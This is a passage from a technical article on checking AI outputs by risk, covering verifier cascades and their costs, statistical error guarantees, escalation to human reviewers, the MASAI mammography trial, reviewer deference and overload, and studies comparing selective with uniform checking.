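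Hajihashemi and Shen's own method, OMVV, keeps both weak checks and chooses between them at random for each output. It gradually shifts the odds towards the one that has done better, counting both accuracy and cost. On MATH, the chance of using the smaller model fell from 55% to 19% as problems got harder. OMVV met both 20% targets on all four sets and cost 2% to 10% less than the cheaper single-model run. However, it also used agreement among five answers to the same question as a second signal, and they did not measure how much of the improvement came from that alone.

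*CURVE*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, adjusts acceptance thresholds without any strong checks, partly by weighting verifiers by how well they agree with one another. This avoids the need for labels, but verifiers that share a blind spot will agree even when they are wrong.

### What a cascade costs

When every output gets the first check and a share *p* goes on to the second, the average cost is

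first check + *p* × second check

If the first check costs $0.001, the second costs $0.05 and 8% of outputs go on to the second, the average cost per output is $0.001 + 0.08 × $0.05 = $0.005, a tenth of the cost of using the second check on everything. A cascade can also cost more than using the second check alone. If the first check cost $0.02 and settled only 30% of outputs, the average would be $0.055. The share of outputs that reaches a person usually matters more than the price of the earlier checks. If 1% of outputs go to a person at $10 each, that adds $0.10 per output, twenty times the average cost of the automated checks in the first example.

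*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between cost and error for a Google DeepMind classifier that screens requests to Gemini models. A probe scored each request first, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of classifying it with a language model. Requests with very high or very low scores got an immediate verdict, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the rest. When Flash judged 8% of requests, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone.

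They also report that a cascade could beat Flash at about 2% of its cost. By the formula, sending 8% of average requests to Flash would cost at least 8% as much as sending them all, so the cascade must have sent fewer requests or shorter ones. Past a certain point, sending more requests to Flash increased the error rate because Flash began to overrule correct verdicts from the probe. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every budget, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. Both models are now old. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the low cost is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

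Kramár and colleagues chose the two thresholds separately instead of placing them at equal distances from the probe's cut-off. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all traffic is harmless. These weights serve the same purpose as *L* and *R*, and when they are unequal, the band between the thresholds should extend further on one side of the cut-off than on the other.

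A cascade can also save money by declining to answer early. Small and large models tend to do badly on the same questions, so a very low score from the small model suggests that the large one will fail too. Zellinger and colleagues gave each model in a cascade two thresholds. Below the higher one, the model passes the question on, and below the lower one, the whole system declines to answer. In their example, the large model declines 30% of questions. If the small model flags a fifth of those in advance, and four out of five of its flags are correct, the system stops early on 7.5% of questions. Its cost falls by 6.75%, and it declines 31.5% of questions instead of 30%.

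Across six benchmarks, early abstention reduced cost by an average of 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while the system declined 4.1% more often. Results varied a lot between pairs of models. A measure combining errors, cost and abstentions improved by 24% when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model preceded a 405-billion-parameter one on a summarisation task, but worsened by 12% for two Qwen models of similar size on school mathematics. Early abstention is therefore mainly useful when the next stage costs far more than the current one. If people have to answer the questions that the system declines, it may save nothing. *Compute When Worth It* applies the same idea within a single model's reasoning, which it stops at an upper threshold when the model is confident and at a lower one when the problem looks unsolvable.

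### Escalating where the second check would help

Most cascades escalate the outputs on which the first check has the lowest confidence. This wastes money when the second check is no better on those outputs. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) instead escalates based on how much it predicts the second check would improve on the first.

One study used McKenzie and colleagues' task of recognising high-stakes conversations. A probe on a small Llama model gave the first verdict and Gemma-3-27B gave the second. For each labelled conversation, the researchers subtracted the probability that the probe gave to the correct verdict from the probability that Gemma gave to it. They trained a second probe to predict this difference, and the system escalated a conversation to Gemma when the prediction was above a threshold.

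In one example, the first probe correctly scored a radiology report on a wrist as low-stakes, while Gemma rated it high-stakes with near certainty. An uncertainty rule would have escalated the report and could have replaced the correct verdict with a wrong one, but the new probe predicted that escalation would do harm.

When at most 35% of conversations could be escalated, choosing them by predicted improvement was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than choosing by uncertainty. The advantage grew to 6.6 points when the second check was a small Llama model that was worse on average than the probe it was meant to correct. Even with a limit of 80%, the predicted-improvement rule escalated only about 35% of conversations to this weak model, because further calls did not help, while the uncertainty rule used its whole allowance. This is a strong argument against fixed escalation quotas, although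 the method needs a labelled sample on which both checks have run. The second probe's predictions were also rough. For the strong model, their rank correlation with the true improvement was 0.33.

### What a guarantee covers

The 14.3% selective error rate in the ten-output example came from one error in seven outputs. With so few outputs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 45%. A statistical guarantee accounts for this uncertainty by requiring the upper end of the plausible range, rather than the measured rate, to stay below the target.

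Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied this to models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. Mistral-7B judged first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4-turbo, all long obsolete. If a model's confidence was below its threshold, the next one judged, and if none was confident enough, the system gave no verdict. To set a threshold, Jung and colleagues started with a very strict one and used up to 500 labelled comparisons to calculate the highest plausible rate of disagreement with people. They lowered the threshold step by step and stopped before this rate exceeded the target.

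The table shows how often each method reached 90% agreement with people over 1,000 random splits of a set of summaries.

| Method | Comparisons decided | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold that reached 90% on the labelled sample | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the statistical test | 55.7% | 90.8% |

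Picking the threshold that just met the target on the labelled sample missed the target on new data about half the time, as one would expect. Using the test to pick the threshold met the target reliably, and the cascade still decided almost as many comparisons, though it left 44% undecided. Savings from such a system also look larger than they are, because the reported cost excludes handling the undecided cases. In a separate experiment on chatbot answers, the cascade cost 34.5% less than having GPT-4 judge everything, but it decided only 60.9% of the comparisons.

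Pona and colleagues found a similar gap when they required 80% accuracy. Thresholds chosen only for meeting the target on the sample missed it on new data in 43.6% of 500 trials, compared with 5.6% for thresholds chosen with a statistical test. However, using the test raised the share of conversations escalated from 20.8% to 45.2%, and in a third of the trials no threshold passed.

Strict targets also require many labels. To be 90% sure that the selective error rate is at most 10%, an organisation needs at least 22 labelled outputs above the threshold if none is wrong, or 38 if one is. With no errors, it needs 230 for a limit of 1% and 2,302 for a limit of 0.1%. The guarantee depends on accurate labels, because an error that the labellers miss counts as a right answer.

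Such a guarantee applies to the average over outputs like those in the sample. It can hold while the severe tier does far worse, as can a limit on disclosures across all outputs. It also doesn't show whether a particular output is right.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set one threshold for all questions to keep errors at or below 10%, then changed the proportions of different kinds of question. The error rate then exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for groups defined by subject and difficulty eliminated the violations on ARC-Challenge for two of the three small models tested, but the share of answers released fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, the system declined to answer most questions.

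Kiyani and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require future outputs to resemble past ones. But it too is an average, this time over the whole run, so it can hold over a year even if one week goes badly. It also limits the false acceptance rate but not the selective error rate, which still rises when more of the outputs are wrong.

To guarantee an error limit for each tier, an organisation has to calibrate each tier separately, and it must use a stricter test if all the guarantees are to hold at once. With three tiers and 90% certainty overall, a simple correction allows each tier a third of the 10% chance of failure. Showing that a tier meets a 1% error limit then takes 339 error-free labelled outputs instead of 230. The routine tier in the earlier example produces that many in a morning. The severe tier, with ten outputs a day, needs at least 34 days, and showing that it meets a limit of one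 error in 1,000 would take more than seven months even without the correction. Until the severe tier has enough labelled outputs, the organisation should send every severe output to the strong check, whatever its confidence score.

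## Sending outputs to human reviewers

The strong check for a severe output is usually a human reviewer. The examples so far have mostly assumed that a review costs $10, starts immediately and catches 90% of the errors. In practice, reviewers can read only a limited number of outputs a day, the rest wait in a queue, and the share of errors they catch depends on what they receive and how much of it.

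### When a person should decide

Escalation thresholds depend mainly on how likely the machine is to be wrong. Learning to defer, a family of methods for dividing decisions between machines and people, also considers how likely the person is to be wrong about the same output. Let *m* be the probability that the machine's output is wrong, *p* the probability that it is still wrong after review, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of the review. The organisation should send the output to a person when

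*pL* + *c* < *mL*

Suppose an error would cost $500 and the machine gets 10% of such outputs wrong, so releasing one without review has an expected loss of $50. If 4% would still be wrong after a $10 review, the expected cost with review is $20 + $10 = $30, so review is worthwhile. If 9% would still be wrong, the expected cost with review is $45 + $10 = $55, and the organisation should release the output without review, even though the reviewer would improve it slightly. A rule based only on the machine's confidence would treat both cases the same way.

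In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) trace learning to defer to a 2018 criticism that Chow's approach ignored the skill of whoever received the rejected cases. Many later methods needed every reviewer's opinion on every training case, which few organisations have. Alves and colleagues need only one reviewer's decision per past case, and they use these decisions to train a single model that predicts how likely each reviewer is to be right about a new case.

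### A limited number of reviews a day

If one reviewer is better than everyone else, the rule above sends that person everything worth reviewing. A daily limit makes this impossible and can change who should get which output. The table shows expected losses for four invented outputs, including the $10 cost of each review.

| Output | No review | Specialist reviews | Generalist reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
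| Account action | $250 | $30 | $70 |
| Contract question | $200 | $30 | $160 |
| Refund | $60 | $20 | $22 |
| Meeting note | $5 | $11 | $11 |

With no limit on time, the specialist would review the first three outputs and save $430. If each reviewer has time for only one, and the specialist reviews the account action, which is the riskiest output, while the generalist reviews the contract question, they save $220 + $40 = $260. Swapping the two assignments saves $170 + $180 = $350, because the generalist is almost as good as the specialist on account actions but much worse on contracts. The refund goes out unreviewed, although a review would save more than it costs.

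In the example, giving the specialist time to review a second output would increase the saving by $78, compared with $38 for the generalist. These amounts are the shadow prices of the reviewers' time.

Alves and colleagues use a constraint solver to find the best assignment of a whole batch to reviewers. The operator enters each reviewer's workload limit when the batch arrives, so the system doesn't need retraining when somebody has a day off. In tests on bank fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. They used simulations because large public datasets with several people's decisions are rare. The result supports the assignment method but shows little about real teams, because simulated analysts don't get tired.

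Alves and colleagues also warn against training the machine only for the cases it is expected to keep. It would then be weakest on the cases it has to decide when reviewers are away.

### The cost of waiting

A fixed price per review works while reviewers have time to spare. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) uses one for a cascade that ends with a human expert. Once a queue forms, each new output also delays those that arrive after it, and a fixed price doesn't account for that delay.

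*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in the cost of a review. The main experiments used costs in the same proportions as $100 for an error, $25 for a review and $3 for each round that a question waits. One question arrived per round, and the expert had a 35% chance of completing a review each round. For the last round, the paper's formulas imply that the system should send an answer to the expert if its chance of being right is below 69% when the queue is empty, 35% when four questions are waiting, and 9% when seven are. In earlier rounds, the threshold for an empty queue is at most 69%, because a review may also delay questions that have yet to arrive.

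The same output may therefore be reviewed on a quiet morning but not on a busy afternoon. This variation makes sense for a policy answer but not for an action that could disclose a medical record. The system in this model can only release an answer or queue it. An organisation that can also withhold outputs should hold severe ones until a reviewer is free, and let only lower-tier outputs skip review when the queue is long.

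Saketos and colleagues also study what such a system can learn from its reviewers. Like a system with self-adjusting thresholds, it can't detect errors in the answers it releases unchecked. Their method handles this by using the lower end of the plausible range for accuracy at each confidence level, rather than by adding random checks. This cautious estimate rises as reviews accumulate, so the system tends to send answers for review until there is enough evidence that they are reliable.

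On medical exam questions, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its samples agreed. A policy that treated the share of agreeing samples as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of the best policy that learned from reviews on these questions. The experiments used only small Qwen models and assumed that the expert never makes mistakes.

### Outputs that no available model gets right

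Spending more on models doesn't always remove the need for people. In *The Differential Reasoning Router*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a system at the online furniture retailer Wayfair that decides whether a photo meets the 11 rules for a product's main picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and now old model, judged 1,405 photos once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off.

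| Policy | Right decisions | Photos sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 68.0% | 0% |
| Reasoning on | 69.3% | 0% |
| Perfect choice between the two | 79.1% | 0% |
| Escalate when the model's stated confidence is low | 82.0% | 20.0% |
| Lyu and colleagues' router | 82.8% | 21.7% |

Both modes failed on 20.9% of the photos, so even a perfect choice between them would succeed on at most 79.1%. The router is a small network that predicts whether each mode will succeed and whether both will fail. It sends a photo to a person if both modes are likely to fail or if neither looks reliable enough.

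Lyu and colleagues count every human decision as right, so sending photos to people is bound to look useful. Their router got 82.8% of decisions right. Sending the same number of photos at random would have given about 76%, so choosing them well added about 7 points. If the reviewers were right only 90% of the time, the router's result would fall to 80.7%. Its lead over the simple confidence rule is too small to be meaningful, especially as it sent more photos to people, though it used fewer reasoning tokens. About 22% of the decisions it made without a person were wrong.

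Both modes failed together mostly on the subjective rules. They both misjudged whether the product was the main focus in 17.4% of photos, but they never both failed on an objective rule such as the ban on added text. Human reviewers sometimes disagree about the subjective rules too, so writing clearer rules may prevent more errors than paying for more reviews.

### A randomised trial of tiered reading

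The best evidence on giving riskier cases more human checking comes from breast cancer screening, where European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women at four sites in Sweden to either reading by two radiologists or a tiered procedure.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a tiered procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The image-analysis system Transpara gave each screening examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In both groups, the second radiologist could see the first one's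 assessment.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports this rate along with sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening found) and specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared). The other figures in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

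| | AI-supported, one or two readers | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed (105,915 in total) | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group needed 44.2% fewer readings. This is a count of readings rather than minutes, so the saving in time may be different.

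The researchers decided beforehand to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI-supported group. The rate was 0.88 times that of the other group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the procedure met the standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, there were 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, with a plausible range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

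The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret, because finding cancers that would never have caused harm also raises sensitivity. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial also cannot show how much of the result came from triage. The AI marked suspicious areas on the images for examinations with scores of 8 to 10. Radiologists in the AI-supported group saw every risk score and were told to recall the women in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Any of these could have increased the number of cancers found and made up for those missed for lack of a second reader. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. To isolate the effect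 of triage, a trial would need another group in which two radiologists read every examination with the same scores, marks and instructions.

The risk score was also better at identifying cancers that radiologists find than cancers they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, tested the same version of Transpara, which gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5%, but the second barely changed, at 44.5%. Many interval cancers probably weren't visible at screening, and 45% is far more than the 10% expected by chance. But an organisation that buys second reviews should test its risk score on errors that the first reviewer missed, because those are the only errors a second reviewer can add to the ones already caught.

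### What carries over to text and code

MASAI supports the idea that a risk score can reduce second reviews without a large loss of safety. It does not support releasing low-risk outputs unread, because at least one radiologist read every examination. The 44% saving came from removing second reviews, so it does not apply to an organisation that has only one person review each output.

Radiologists in the trial answered a narrow question, whether to recall the woman, and most of them read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Cancers they missed were usually discovered later. A person reviewing a report or a program has to look for many kinds of error, and the ones they miss may never be discovered.

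Evidence from more open-ended medical work is less encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors who use AI, found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial tested assistance rather than triage, but it shows that people can fail to benefit from good AI advice.

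### Deference to the machine

Wrong AI advice can make human reviewers less accurate. In studies that Sánchez reviews, the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Training in how AI works did not prevent doctors from following wrong advice. Reviewers' skills may also fade with routine AI use. In one before-and-after study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards. Most of this evidence comes from small or non-randomised studies, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

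Deference to the machine can greatly reduce the value of a review. If a reviewer who would otherwise catch 90% of errors defers a third of the time, the share caught falls to 60%. For the severe outputs in the earlier example, that would raise the expected loss left after review from $20 to $80 per output.

An AI-written critique doesn't necessarily help the reviewer find the important errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert programmers given a language model's review of the code found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

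A sensible precaution is to have reviewers form their own opinion before seeing the AI's output. Radiologists in MASAI partly did this, reading each examination before seeing the AI's marks, although they could already see its risk score. For text, the reviewer could look up the supplier's policy before reading the model's answer.

### More work than reviewers can read

When developers use AI to write code, the number of changes to review can grow faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The typical change had also become longer.

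| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed feedback and to have handled most of the extra work by approving it without comment. But they may have read some of those pull requests carefully before approving them.

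The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the rate of fixes after release. Perhaps the lost human reviews had prevented few such errors, or the AI reviews caught them instead. Subtler problems may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues call these measures coarse, and the results are weak evidence that the company lost nothing by having fewer human reviews.

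Developers elsewhere report similar pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Among those who compared their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Fifty-six percent said review left them more mentally drained, while 24% disagreed. These are self-reports, and only about 9% of the people invited took part.

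Developers who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, possibly because developers with the most to review were the most likely to try it. Newman and colleagues recommend that developers get an AI review of their code and respond to it before submitting the code to a colleague.

In interviews, developers also said they used to read a change less closely if its author had a good record, but this works badly when they don't know how much of the code the author wrote or even read. An organisation can use explicit tiers to judge risk instead, and should limit how many reviews each person does in a day. Otherwise, tired reviewers will decide for themselves what to skim.

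None of these figures measures the share of errors a tired reviewer misses. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of fatigue and deference among people who review AI-written code. Until more such studies exist, an organisation has to measure these effects in its own reviewers.

### Reviewers who see only hard cases

An organisation should measure its reviewers' catch rate on the outputs that actually reach them. When the earlier checks work well, they remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones. In a random pilot sample where 60 of 100 errors are obvious, the reviewer catches 81. If only 10 of every 100 errors in the review queue are obvious, the reviewer catches about 64. An organisation that used the pilot figure would expect 19 errors per 100 to get through, but about 36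 would.

Escalated outputs may also take longer to review than ordinary ones, as Saketos and colleagues point out, so a pilot that uses ordinary outputs can underestimate both the cost of a review and the length of the queue.

A queue of hard cases also makes the model look less accurate to reviewers than it is. At Wayfair, the model without reasoning was wrong on 32% of all photos but on 60% of those that the router sent to people. Reviewers who see only such cases may start rejecting correct outputs. The random checks that keep escalation thresholds accurate can help, because they add ordinary outputs to the queue. Reviewers should not know which outputs were selected at random.

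## Testing risk-based checking against uniform checking

Sorting outputs by risk costs money because the organisation has to label a pilot sample, score every output and keep its thresholds up to date. Uniform checking has none of these costs, so risk-based checking is worthwhile only if it prevents more loss on the same total budget.

### What a fair test needs

Both policies should have the same checks available and spend the same amount, including the cost of deciding which outputs to check. The uniform policy should use the best check it can afford. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs a day, allocating $150 by risk left $416 of expected loss. Model checks on everything plus ten randomly chosen human reviews left $2,196, but that was a weak form of uniform checking. Suppose a better model check costs 15 cents per output and removes 80% of the loss. Using it on all 1,000 outputs also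 costs $150 and leaves $1,108.

The risk-based plan can use the better check too, for the severe and moderate outputs. It would keep the ten human reviews of severe outputs and spend the last $35 on 5-cent checks of 700 routine outputs. That leaves $238. Risk-based checking is still better, but by $870 a day instead of $1,780.

A fair test has to measure loss as well as accuracy. The severe outputs in this example account for only one of the day's 55 expected errors but 90% of the expected loss.

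The test should also include simple alternatives, such as a longer first attempt, one fixed rule per task type, or a random choice of outputs to check. The easiest way to compare them is to run every check on every output in a labelled sample, then calculate how much of the budget each policy would have used and which errors it would have caught. Because every policy is compared on the same outputs, none can look better just because it got easier ones.

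### A second look or a longer first one

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) included the longer first attempt. The researchers gave 500 competition mathematics problems to Qwen3-4B, a small model, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. A classifier selected which answers the model should check. The model ran at least two tests on each selected answer, such as substituting it back into the problem, and repaired the answer if they failed.

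| Policy | Right answers | Tokens per problem | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only, limit of 4,096 | 59.0% | 4,313 | 0% |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| First attempt only, limit of 8,192 | 76.0% | 5,124 | 0% |

Selective checking used 26.8% fewer tokens after the first answer than checking everything, but only 13% fewer in total. Neither figure includes the classifier's compute. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.103). The clearest benefit was that selective checking changed about five right answers to wrong ones, instead of eleven.

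Doubling the token limit on the first attempt matched selective checking while using 28% fewer tokens. This policy is uniform because every problem gets the same limit, but the model stops early on easy problems, so the extra tokens go mostly to hard ones. The original limit had cut off 45% of first attempts, and only 12% of those answers were right, compared with 98% of the finished ones. The classifier was therefore mostly detecting unfinished answers. Judging by these figures, a fixed rule of checking all the unfinished answers and no others would have reached about 75.7%. An organisation should try a higher limit before building a router.

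On easier, grade-school problems, the classifier selected only 3% of answers for checking. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.5%, while checking every answer brought no gain. A longer first attempt again did as well with fewer tokens. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3% because the model introduced more errors than it fixed. A check that only accepts or rejects answers can't make a right answer wrong, although it can still reject one.

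### A fixed rule against trained routers

In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems using four methods: answering directly, correcting its own work, and two in which several copies of the model work together. The last two solved the most problems (85% and 89%) but used over 400,000 tokens per problem. The table compares policies on 423 problems set aside for testing.

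| Policy | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer to every problem | 56.3% | 18,200 |
| One rule per difficulty tier | 65.0% | 28,900 |
| Router trained on problem text and metadata | 61.2% | 41,600 |
| gpt-oss-120b as router | 73.8% | 71,300 |
| Self-correction only when confidence is low | 78.0% | 45,000 |
| Self-correction on every problem | 78.5% | 47,600 |

For each problem, the tier rule used the method that had most often been the successful one with the fewest tokens at that difficulty level. It solved more problems than the trained router and used fewer tokens. Another trained router, which used only the metadata, did no better.

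But the tier rule was hardly better than chance. Picking 36% of the problems at random for self-correction and answering the rest directly would have used the same number of tokens and solved about 64.4%. A random mixture with the trained router's budget would have solved about 74%. Routers can do worse than a random mixture if they send a few problems to methods that use a great many tokens and don't help enough.

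Uniform self-correction also did better than using gpt-oss-120b as a router, and roughly tied with the confidence rule. Under that rule, the model first estimated how likely it was to solve the problem, and used self-correction if the estimate was below 70%. A random mixture using the same compute would have solved about 76.5% of the problems, so the confidence signal added perhaps 1.5 points. With 423 problems, each of these percentages is uncertain by about four points. Including the compute used for routing made little difference, because routing took fewer than 1,000 tokens per problem.

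The tier rule does not always perform better. In six further comparisons, trained routers solved clearly more problems in the three with Gemma-4-31B, but not in the three with gpt-oss-120b. These comparisons did not hold token use equal. On the mathematics problems, the new gpt-oss-120b router used 151,700 tokens per problem, more than three times as many as uniform self-correction, and solved only 66.7% of its test problems.

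### Gains that depend on the baseline

The largest relative gain that Zhai and colleagues report for their shadow-price method is 12.8%. With a budget of three samples per question, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on competition problems rose from 49.1% under uniform sampling to 55.4%. However, uniform sampling was limited to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples per question, so it used two and left a third of the budget unused. Random allocation, which used nearly the whole budget, reached 51.5%. Compared with that, the shadow-price method's gain is 3.9 points, or 7.6%.

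Even that may be too high, because the figures may include questions the classifier was trained on. The method's accuracy on these problems varied by only about 0.1 points across three random splits of the 200 questions, which would be surprising if each result came from 40 unseen questions.

In *Anytime Verified Agents*, Patel (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, along with GPT-4o. The system divides one budget among searching for solutions, drawing samples and verifying them, based on its uncertainty and how much each step is expected to improve reliability. On mathematics, code and questions that require combining several facts, it needed a smaller budget than fixed-depth search, self-consistency or verifying everything to reach the same reliability. Comparing budgets at equal reliability is a sound design, and the result is evidence that selective checking can also help with stronger models.

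*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) tests a method that ranks the intermediate steps of a solution before verifying them. The paper reports higher accuracy than majority voting, best-of-N and beam search, with 44% fewer verifier calls. That figure excludes the compute used for ranking, so the reduction in total compute may be smaller.

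### Checking an agent's steps

The case for selective checking is stronger for agents that take dozens of steps per task. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) had the agent model MiniMax-M2.7 try to fix the 500 software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified. At each step selected for checking, the agent proposed several actions and a verifier picked one.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Bugs fixed | Cost relative to no checks |
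|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step, by MiniMax-M2.7 itself | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Every step, by a small untrained verifier | 100% | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Every fifth step, by MiniMax-M2.7 | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Closing steps only, by MiniMax-M2.7 | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| Steps that a small trained verifier scored low | 3% | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The cost difference is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The best selective policy fixed about nine more bugs than no checking, but repeated runs of the same policy typically differed by several bugs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the same pattern. Selective checking fixed 74.3% of bugs at 1.13 times the cost, while having the model check every one of its own steps fixed 72.7% at 3.99 times the cost.

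A fixed rule of checking only the steps that finish a task achieved about two-thirds of the gain over no checking, though the researchers ran it only once. Checking every fifth step did not help, so it matters which steps the verifier sees. More checks could also do harm. On 202 of the tasks, the agent fixed 72.3% of bugs when one trained verifier checked about one step in 200, 67.2% when that verifier checked every step, and 68.5% with no checks.

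Zou and colleagues leave out the compute used by the small verifier, which scores every step to decide which ones need checking, and by the model that identifies closing steps. Including it would narrow the gap between 1.09 and 3.35, but a verifier with 4 billion parameters is unlikely to eliminate it.

### How good the signal must be

In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) studied how a weak signal affects the division of a budget of repeated attempts among problems. The uniform policy gave attempts in turn to every problem still unsolved, and the risk-based policy favoured problems that the signal rated more likely to be solved. Bae then added noise to the signal. The table shows the results for Pythia-1.4B, a very weak model, with an average of 16 attempts per problem and a verifier that made no mistakes. A rank correlation of 1 means the signal orders the problems perfectly, and 0 means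 it is useless.

| Rank correlation between signal and true success rate | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | +12.2 points |
| 0.67 | +4.2 points |
| 0.50 | +1.9 points |
| 0.42 | +0.6 points |
| 0.29 | −0.8 points |

On the hardest problem sets, signals based on the problem text had correlations of 0.05 to 0.58 and gained at most 1.7 points at this budget. Only a related model's past results on the same problems worked well. An organisation will have such records for tests it runs repeatedly, but not for new customer questions.

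The verifier's accuracy mattered as much as the signal. On these sets, the gain fell by about 40% when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and almost disappeared at 5%. Each problem had so many failed attempts that, at 5%, the verifier accepted a wrong answer to most of the unsolvable problems, which removed them from the queue.

Sorting by difficulty can fail even when the difficulty estimates are perfect. Bae tested a rule that gave the easiest third of problems 21 attempts, the middle third 30 and the hardest third 45, scaled to the budget. The share of problems Pythia-1.4B solved was about 2.9 points lower than with equal numbers of attempts, because the rule gave the most attempts to problems the model could hardly ever solve. The same rule raised the share solved by about 2.4 points for Llama-3-70B, which succeeded on almost half of its attempts. Of 221 papers on dividing compute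 that Bae surveyed, at least 13 give the hardest problems the most attempts. Bae did not test current models, and the exact points where the rule breaks even will differ for them.

### Two code review systems

OpenAI and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, both have AI review all or most of the code their engineers propose, but they allocate the work differently. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's system, which automatically reviews every internal pull request and can read the whole repository and run code.

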